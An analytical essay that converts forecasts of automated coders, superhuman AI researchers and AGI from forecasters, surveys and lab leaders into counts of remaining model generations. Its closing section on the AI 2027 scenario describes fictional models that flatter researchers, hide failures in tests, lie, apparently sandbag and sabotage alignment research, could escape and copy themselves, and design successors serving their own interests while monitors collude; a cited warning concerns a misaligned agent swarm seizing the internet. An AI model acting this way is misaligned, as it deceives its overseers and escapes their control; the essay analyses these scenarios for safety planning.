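The AI Futures Project forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by estimating how capable an AI would have to be to qualify. Its original model made this estimate using METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one that extrapolates coding uplift and one that extrapolates revenue.

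Kokotajlo's simple calculation from uplift puts the AC in May 2028, but the date depends heavily on how fast uplift's excess over 1 doubles. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, estimated uplift rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. The excess therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The second survey covered Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives November 2027, one base model sooner.

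A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that uplift measures how much AI helps human programmers, not whether it can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all the coding. That is reasonable for most of the progress toward full automation, but a few tasks that only humans can do could delay the AC long after uplift becomes very large.

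The revenue method relies on the AI Futures Project's data, in which the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an AC would earn. Several readers thought this was the weakest method, because a company can sell more without getting closer to an AI that codes alone. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon.

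Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but the methods are not fully independent because he guessed the parameters for each. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing values but admit that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

Their August medians for the AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), or about 2, 4 and 6 base models from now. Their 90th-percentile dates were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, or 7, 46 and 88 base models from now.

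The model behind Halstead's forecast gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because alignment and sound reasoning might improve more slowly than narrow technical skill and become the bottleneck. At six-month spacing, the lower figures imply a 60% chance that the AC arrives within about six base models (37.3 ÷ 6 = 6.2) and an 80% chance within about sixteen (97.3 ÷ 6 = 16.2).

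All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group explicitly adopted this assumption in August, after finding that its published materials implied an adjustment for deliberate slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed none. The counts therefore don't allow for deliberate slowdowns, which Anthropic's delays have already made slightly unrealistic.

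The group's newest forecasts concern later milestones. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had sped up AI progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The authors then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR | Base models by then |
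|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | 0.4 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | 1.2 or 1.5 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | 1.2 or 2.0 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | about 2 |
| Trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | 3.1 |

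The group expects SAR in 2027 and gives TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The end of 2027 is 12.8 months away, enough time for about two base models, so the forecast implies roughly even odds that a leading company will reach TED-AI within two more base models.

Much of this depends on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup at Anthropic from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and attributed only "perhaps" 80% of the speedup to AI. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the full model's dates later. Still, the simpler extrapolations reach 2027 or 2028 without assuming that AI speeds up research any further.

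An AI that makes human researchers unnecessary would presumably make human programmers unnecessary too. Halstead's and Lifland's August medians for the AC, in 2029 and 2030, are therefore probably later than their current medians.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler model, with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Let f be the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, L the amount of human labor, C the amount of compute and S the efficiency of algorithms. Then:

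rate of improvement in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L ÷ (1 − f) units of labor. That is twice as much labor per task if AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much if it does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Better algorithms raise effective compute (C × S), which raises f along an S-shaped curve, and that speeds up the next improvement.

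Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In the model, AI never automates 100% of the work, so the milestone is 99%, and there is no separate gain from superhuman research taste. The median date for the milestone is 2032 (given in the note as both "mid-2032" and "late 2032"), or 11 to 12 base models from now.

The S-shaped curve also gives a count that doesn't depend on a date. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes 4.6 units on the curve (ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01)), and each unit takes between e^1.5 and e^4.2 times as much effective compute. The total increase is between 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold, or 1.5 to 4.2 hundredfold steps. Dividing the time until 2032 by the standard 18 months per step gives 3.7 to 4.0 steps, near the top of that range. The date-based count is probably high because Kwa assumes slower growth. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 5-fold, so effective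 compute initially grows 13-fold a year and a hundredfold step takes about 21 months instead of 18.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In Kwa's model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. The start of 2036 is 18 base models away.

### Forecasts that rest more on judgment

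Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses the same trends but no single model. Greenblatt forecasts "AI R&D parity", the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. The median forecast is early 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Greenblatt gives about a 26% chance of full automation, where firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%, by the end of 2028, which is about four base models away (24.8 months ÷ 6 months per model = 4.1).

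The main evidence was how well AI did on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Greenblatt had agents do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

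Much AI research is unlike these easy-to-verify tasks, because checking an idea may require an expensive experiment and choosing the idea requires judgment. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general agentic ability. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* added that a large team of people who each knew little about the project could have done many of the same tasks by fixing one failing test at a time. On that view, the agents' real horizon might be days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed but replied that AI might speed up research a great deal even with a horizon that short. The slower progress in judgment and the possibly shorter horizon are both reasons not to take "months of work" as a sign that full automation is close.

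Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, assuming they would, the year they expected that agreement.

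The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a median of 2047. If the other 20% covers it happening after 2100 or never, the experts' overall median is the date by which their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). Spreading their probability evenly between 2050 and 2065 puts that date near the start of 2058, which is 62 base models away instead of 47. This adjustment is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

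The panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest that its dates are too late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate for Mythos Preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings longer, so models would have reached it around September 2026 if this horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate for METR's usual 50% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. But replacing people in every office occupation is a much broader task than passing a benchmark, and we can't tell from the error on one how large the error on the other will be.

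Other groups' forecasts fall in between. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had a median of February 2033 for AGI on September 4, 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* also lists 2033 as the site's median in February 2026. Assuming no slowdown or catastrophe, forecasters at Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

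### The dates as counts

The table converts each date at the three standard spacings. Cotra's forecast comes from Greenblatt's post and uses a nearly identical definition of parity.

| Forecast and milestone | Median date | Releases (2 months) | Base models (6 months) | Hundredfold compute steps (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AC (August) | November 2027 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| AI Futures Project, SAR (November) | During 2027 | up to 6 | up to 2.1 | up to 0.7 |
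| AI Futures Project, TED-AI (November) | 35–65% before 2028 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI (August) | November 2028 | 12 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Halstead, AC (August) | January 2029 | 13 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Lifland, AC (August) | January 2030 | 19 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Cotra, AI research parity | Early 2030 | 19 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt, AI R&D parity | Early 2031 | 25 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| METR's simpler model, 99% automation | Mid- to late 2032 | 33–36 | 11–12 | 3.7–4.0 |
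| Metaculus, AGI | February 2033 | 37 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Sentinel, superintelligence | 2039 | 75 | 25 | 8.4 |
| Superforecasters, AGI if before 2100 | 2047 | 123 | 41 | 14 |
| Experts, AGI if before 2100 | 2050 | 141 | 47 | 16 |

The last rows should not be taken literally, because sixteen steps of 100x each would multiply effective compute by 10^32 before 2050, and no forecaster discussed here predicts that. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 probably expects either much slower progress or obstacles that more compute won't remove. If progress slows, developers will probably release base models less often. At an average of one every two years, only 12 would arrive by 2050, about as many as METR's model implies for 2032 at one every six months. So the experts could be expecting roughly the same number of generations as Kwa, spread over four times as long.

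### Different milestones or a different pace?

The count depends a lot on the milestone, even within one person's forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo put TED-AI a year after the AC, or two base models later. Cotra expects parity in AI research in early 2030 and in AI production, which includes physical industry, in mid-2032, nearly five base models later. Greenblatt's broadest milestone covers manufacturing, mining and war as well as research, and its median is late 2034, seven or eight base models after parity in AI research.

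When forecasters date the same event, their remaining disagreement is about pace or how far away the event is. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for the AC were 26 months apart, or 4.3 base models. Cotra and Greenblatt differ on research parity by about a year, or two base models. Among these four forecasters, then, the choice of milestone changes the count about as much as the choice of forecaster.

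TED-AI has to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the expert panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. The panel's milestone is easier, yet its median date is more than 20 years later. The price limit, the requirement that the system be on sale and the need for most panelists to agree would all add time, as would any slowdown the panelists expect. But Sentinel's median for superintelligence, a much harder milestone, is 11 years before the panel's median for AGI. Most of the gap of about 45 base models between the panel and the AI Futures Project therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how hard the remaining problems are.

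Definitions can matter far more when respondents haven't thought them through. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. If a new base model comes out every six months, those dates are 138 base models apart.

Subtracting one median from another also overstates how many generations fall between two events. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, or seven base models. But if research parity arrives before 2035, his median wait from then until TED-AI is about 1.75 years, or three or four base models. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances combine across stages, pushing the median for the later event further out than the usual wait would suggest. Greenblatt also thinks an early first milestone makes a short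 wait more likely. A safety team that hopes to use the first automated researchers to prepare for TED-AI should therefore plan for three or four more base models.

In AI Futures Project's August forecasts, the model allowed some very fast jumps from the AC to TED-AI. Halstead thought it might be missing research steps that can't be done in parallel, and so imposed a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the simulations. At the standard spacing, this guarantees about one more base model between the two milestones in those simulations.

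### Revisions worth several generations

In one quarter, Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is about three base models earlier (16.5 months ÷ 6 months per model = 2.75). Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030, or three to four models earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had revised its time-horizon measurements and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered the time horizon that an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

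That last change alone removed 1.6 doublings (log2 3), or about six months at the new rate. So roughly one of the three base models dropped out of the count because Kokotajlo changed the target, and most of the rest because progress looked faster. Only the change of target clearly reduces the amount of progress still needed, so the true count may have fallen by less than three.

The count fell further by August:

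| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Median for the AC | Base models left at that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 7.8 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 4.5 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 2.5 |

About seven and a half months passed between the first forecast and the last. That is long enough for one base model, but the count fell by five. A small part of this drop may reflect the group's decision to assume no deliberate slowdown.

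At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) cut this to about 15%, because companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without producing any very large jump. At that point, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days (5.6 months). By early 2026, the doubling time for 2025 looked more like 3.5 months, and Greenblatt raised the estimate to about 26%, warning that it could change again on further thought.

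*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar swing across the field. Pessimism peaked around October 2025, then Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that agents could handle substantial projects. Yet the capabilities index had been rising at its faster rate since September 2024. Some forecasters therefore responded to a trend that had been visible for a year only when it produced something they could use.

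Forecasters can also overreact to a single model. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January median. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks, but her January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

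The survey groups change their forecasts less. On a separate question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of the panel's experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale after nine months. Stable forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, and this panel has a record of underestimating progress, but stability still affects how people can use the counts. The panel's count could be off by ten base models and still leave time for decades of work. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026. That is a shift of four base models at the standard spacing, and only about two now remain before his median.

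## What counts do lab leaders' statements imply?

Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of 2026. He gave that date to TIME in August, in the interviews for Heath's (2026) *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, so at the standard two months between releases the next model is due in mid-January. As of December 6, 25 days of the year remain, so no further generation is due before Altman's date. If he is right, the system already exists, perhaps as the internal model from November, or is nearly finished.

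The public would probably get the system later. Anthropic's employees had Mythos about four months before most outsiders did. With the same lag, a system that OpenAI finished on December 31 would come out at the end of April 2027, 4.8 months from now, or about two releases away (4.8 ÷ 2 = 2.4).

钛媒体's September article *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end") reports that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI. That percentage can't reflect a steady rate of progress. If the last 20% took the four months from September to December, the first 80% would have taken 16 months at the same pace, and OpenAI would have started from nothing in May 2025.

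### OpenAI's other two endpoints

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His statement implies that zero model generations remain before AGI. OpenAI has since released another model.

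Astra is public, so outsiders can at least examine it. Brockman called it a "generational leap", and OpenAI said it trained Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Yet Astra only tied with its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. The tie is a reason to doubt that AGI began with this release, though it doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Brockman didn't claim that Astra had passed a test based on this definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

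The company's target for automating research is more useful for a count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) says the company is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. March 2028 is 15.3 months away, or about 8 releases, 2.5 base models and 0.8 of a hundredfold compute step.

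For alignment researchers, this may be the most important endpoint of the three. Leike hopes that humans need only build a trustworthy model that matches them at alignment research, and OpenAI says its automated researcher could also do safety and alignment work. On OpenAI's schedule, two or three more base models would arrive by the time such a system exists, though it could be good enough to do the research before anyone knows whether to trust it.

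### Hassabis and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he means human-level cognition across the full range of human abilities, not just high scores on narrow tests. Hassabis didn't say whether he meant an internal or a public system. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he hopes to work on physics with his own AGI systems and great human scientists. He could do that before any release.

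Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test doesn't work on current products, because their training data covers relativity. Someone would have to pretrain a separate base model on old text, which is much scarcer than modern text, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training data. The test clarifies what Hassabis means by originality, but it would be an awkward way to decide when to stop counting model generations.

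Amodei's latest statement with a clear time limit is from September, when he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027. In November he wrote that AI may be capable of "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding, but the passage that Häggström quotes gives no time limit more specific than "in the near future".

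A forecast for a milestone closer to AGI dates from January 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be two years away, according to a summary by Semafor. The summary quotes his view that AI will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he calls the milestone "a country of geniuses in a data center" and puts it a few years away.

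The table converts all these statements at the standard spacings. Hassabis's window runs from October 22, the date of the earliest reports.

| Speaker and milestone | Internal or public | Date | Releases (2 months) | Base models (6 months) | Hundredfold compute steps (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, AGI | Public | September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altman, AGI | Internal | End of 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
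| Amodei, swarm that could take over the internet | Not stated | March–September 2027 | 2–5 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Amodei, powerful AI | Not stated | January 2028 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Presumably internal | March 2028 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Hassabis, AGI | Not stated | October 2028–October 2029 | 11–17 | 3.8–5.8 | 1.3–1.9 |

Both of Amodei's rows give dates by which something *could* happen, so the dates are probably earlier than his median forecasts. OpenAI's row gives a target, which a company may set early to motivate staff or late to be sure of meeting it. None of the speakers attached a probability to a date.

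### One word, several endpoints

Altman and Hassabis both use the term "AGI", but their dates for it are 22 to 34 months apart, or about four to six base models. Little of this gap can come from one company being ahead, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Most of it must come from different definitions of AGI or different views of how hard the remaining problems are.

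The definitions differ in a way that could explain a gap of several generations. Most paid work doesn't require inventing a new theory, so a system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still lack the originality that Hassabis asks for. In an earlier interview with Big Technology, Hassabis said current systems could play Go at a world-champion level and asked whether one could have invented the game. An AI might do the work of most accountants and programmers years before it could invent something like Go.

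Even within OpenAI, the endpoints are 18 months, or three base models, apart. Brockman dates AGI to September 2026, and the automated researcher is due in March 2028. If Brockman is right, AGI as he uses the word arrives well before AI can do AI research with only supervision. An alignment team that counted only to Brockman's AGI would have no generations left to learn from, while OpenAI's own plan includes two or three more before research is automated.

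### Is Hassabis's date approaching faster than the calendar?

Hassabis's forecast timelines got shorter during 2026. His May statement comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and the others from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He made the June statement in a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) also described.

| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Dates this implies |
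|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Four years, or even sooner | By May 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | June 2029–June 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028–October 2029 |

From June to October, the middle of the window moved from June 2030 to April 2029. The remaining wait fell by 18 months, from 48 to 30, in about four months, which is more than four times as fast as it would have fallen had the date stayed fixed. At six months per base model, the count of remaining base models dropped from eight to five, although there was hardly time for one new base model to arrive.

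Over a longer period, the predicted date moved much less. Hassabis also said "three to five years" in the Big Technology interview, which appears to date from 2025. If so, his estimate of the time remaining stayed the same for at least half a year and then fell by 18 months in one revision. Depending on when in 2025 he spoke, 10 to 22 months passed between that interview and October 2026. His estimate therefore fell by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 months per calendar month. At the lower rate, the predicted date would have moved slightly later.

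Reports of Hassabis's timeline also vary. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India in February. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* summarizes a Semafor interview in which he gave a range that includes both the June and October windows. His October dates also fall entirely within the June forecast once we include the extra year he allowed on either side. He says he is "updating nearer and nearer", so his forecast has probably moved closer, but he speaks in whole years, which is too coarse to show a loss of three base models in four months.

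Amodei's date, by contrast, has moved later, if at all. Kanchwala reports that in January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. A year later he said two years, which points to January 2028, the late end of that range. His predicted wait therefore fell by only about six months in a year, though his 2026 wording also describes a slightly stronger system.

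OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher has not changed. The Decoder reported that the original roadmap already called for an autonomous researcher in early 2028. The implied number of remaining base models falls by one every six months, only because time passes.

### What leaders know, and what they want

Lab leaders know what their companies plan to train next and can try models that outsiders haven't seen, so they should be better at forecasting the next few months. Their advantage probably shrinks quickly after that, because even the developer can't predict what a new base model will be able to do until it exists. Altman's forecast falls within the period when leaders have this advantage, and so does the early end of Amodei's warning about swarms. Hassabis's forecast spans four to six base models, most of which Google probably hasn't begun to train.

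Altman's forecast is therefore the best informed of these, but it is also the hardest to check, because OpenAI would decide whether an internal system counted as AGI and no outsider could test it. OpenAI used to have a reason to be careful with the term, because declaring AGI had contractual consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. Brockman told reporters that this was no longer the case. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without consequence, and 钛媒体 links the year-end claim to the competition for capital.

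Hassabis has similar conflicts of interest. 澎湃新闻 reports that progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, is one reason he expects AGI sooner. Isomorphic says its newest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model of biological molecules, on the hardest cases. Insiders get this kind of evidence early. But Isomorphic also raised $2.1 billion in May, and investors welcome claims that the technology is close.

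It's harder to say which way lobbying shifts the dates. Hassabis argues against regulating AI before people understand it better, and a nearer AGI makes waiting harder to defend, so his forecast goes against his interest there. Altman and Amodei want limits on automated research, and short timelines help their case. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said on the a16z podcast of December 6 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Altman also said limits on recursive self-improvement would be necessary, a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He gave no date, and "singularity" has no agreed threshold, so the remark can't be converted into a count.

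Warnings can also be good for business. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what a leader believes, and Anthropic's training delay is a small example. Opinions from insiders that are unwelcome to their company are also better evidence. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown while his own company was publicizing how much its agents speed up research. Pachocki's forecast of new capabilities at a particular pretraining loss is also more exact than anything the chief executives have offered.

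Lab leaders' forecasts have little track record. OpenAI announced in the fall of 2025 that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and says it met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a success for an insider's forecast made about two base models ahead, but OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring. It also cautions that the speedup in research as a whole will probably be smaller than its figures for code and experiments. Altman's forecast comes due next, at the end of the year, and Amodei's forecast from January 2025 comes due in January 2028.

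Outside forecasters are a useful comparison because they don't have an AI company to finance. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI, which would meet or come close to Hassabis's definition, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Hassabis's window starts ten months later. So forecasters can reach dates as early as his without wanting to raise money. But the outsiders rely partly on what companies report about themselves, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems.

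### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) covers many insiders instead of one. In August, the company surveyed its staff and a sample of US adults. Among respondents, 91% of employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That leaves 37 to 49 months, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year, which is enough time for about six to eight base models or two to three 100-fold increases in compute.

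The milestone is much narrower than AGI. An AI could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a laboratory, so an employee could be among the 91% who said yes and still expect AGI in 2040. The 91% is also the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability they assign to the milestone. The result would be the same if each of them thought the probability was 60%.

The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. They largely agreed about what it could already do, so the gap isn't mainly due to the public being unaware of current models. Anthropic's staff may know something about the rate of progress from their work, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares in it. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Asking people before they join and again a year later would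 help, because a change in the same person's forecast couldn't be explained by who chose to apply.

Employees may also misjudge what they see every day. Their average estimate of coding uplift in April was more than three times the highest figure in METR's study. METR thought its own figures were too low, but the gap is large enough to show that using the best models daily doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how much those models help.

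## How many generations do written scenarios contain?

Scenario writers usually have to say how many models will come before AGI, because they have to name the models, while a lab leader can predict AGI in two years without giving a number. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds six numbered models in two and a half years, and the sixth leads to superintelligence. The table takes the story from Kokotajlo and colleagues and the compute figures, in operations, from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario.

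| Model | Arrival at OpenBrain | Training compute | What is new | What OpenBrain learns about its alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 10^27 | Unreliable personal assistants and coding agents | Nothing specific |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 4 × 10^27 | Makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast | It flatters researchers and, in staged tests, hides its failures |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | Triples the speed of research and never stops training | It could escape and copy itself, but nobody knows whether it would |
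| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 10^28 more | Codes better than any human | It lies less as training goes on, or has become better at lying |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 10^28 more | Does AI research better than any human, at 50 times the old speed | It may be sabotaging alignment research |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not given | Far surpasses human geniuses at AI research | Nothing reliable |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's evidence about its models gets weaker as the models get stronger. OpenBrain catches Agent-1's faults directly. It can train Agent-3 for honesty only where graders can check the answers, and people need several days to check one day of the model's work. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to its network, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts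 about deception and takeover. In the racing ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By then the company's monitors are either obsolete or colluding with the new model. The story has six generations, but OpenBrain gets clear findings from only two or three of them.

### Before and after the Automated Coder

AI 2027 dates its "superhuman coder" to March 2027, when Agent-3 appears. The Automated Coder is a slightly weaker milestone, and a later passage mentions "OpenBrain's automated coder from January", which must be Agent-2. If so, two models come before the Automated Coder and three after it, or three before and two after if Agent-3 is the first to qualify.

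In AI 2027, the average time between generations falls from 10 months between Agent-0 and Agent-2 (two steps in 20 months) to 3.3 months between Agent-2 and Agent-5 (three steps in 10 months). Later steps also contain more progress. Agent-3 arrives two months after Agent-2, and Agent-5 arrives two months after Agent-4, but Agent-2 makes algorithmic research 3 times as fast, while Agent-4 makes it 50 times as fast. The first gap therefore contains 6 months of progress at the pace of unaided human researchers (2 × 3), and the second contains up to 100 months, or more than eight years (2 × 50). The second figure is a maximum because AI 2027 predicts that Agent-4 will run into the limits of its design.

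The next table shows how much the count depends on the unit. It starts with Agent-0 and treats Agent-2 as the Automated Coder.

| What is counted | Up to and including the Automated Coder | After it, up to Agent-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered agents | 3 | 3 |
| New base models | 3 | 0 |
| Public releases | 3 | 1 |
| Numbered agents, then daily updates | 3 | about 300 |

Dean assumes no large pretraining runs in 2027. OpenBrain keeps training the big model it made in 2026, and Agent-4 starts out as a copy of Agent-3. Agent-5 is harder to classify because Agent-4 makes it by rewriting much of its own network as readable code, but nobody pretrains it from scratch. An alignment researcher who counted base models would therefore stop at Agent-2 and leave out Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5, the three models that prove hardest to control.

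Outsiders see even fewer models. OpenBrain releases Agent-0, Agent-1 and a cheap version called Agent-1-mini, but keeps Agent-2 to itself. The only other model the public gets before Agent-5 comes out in 2028 is Agent-3-mini, in July 2027.

The last row comes from a chapter titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". Earlier models stay mostly fixed after training until the next version. Agent-2 works on new tasks every day, OpenBrain trains it on the resulting data, and the next day it runs with updated weights (the network's internal numbers). If every update counts as a generation, there are 59 between mid-January and mid-March, when Agent-3 appears. At the same rate, there would be 304 by mid-November.

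Nobody could study 300 generations in ten months, because OpenBrain needs months of testing just to learn Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses, and the model would change dozens of times before the results came in. Each daily change is tiny, so a safety method that worked on one day's version would probably work on the next day's. The danger is that small changes add up between thorough tests. For a safety team, the useful count in this part of the story is the number of thorough tests it can finish, perhaps three or four in 2027 if each takes three months.

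### The slowdown ending has more models

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, goes back to older models and builds a new series.

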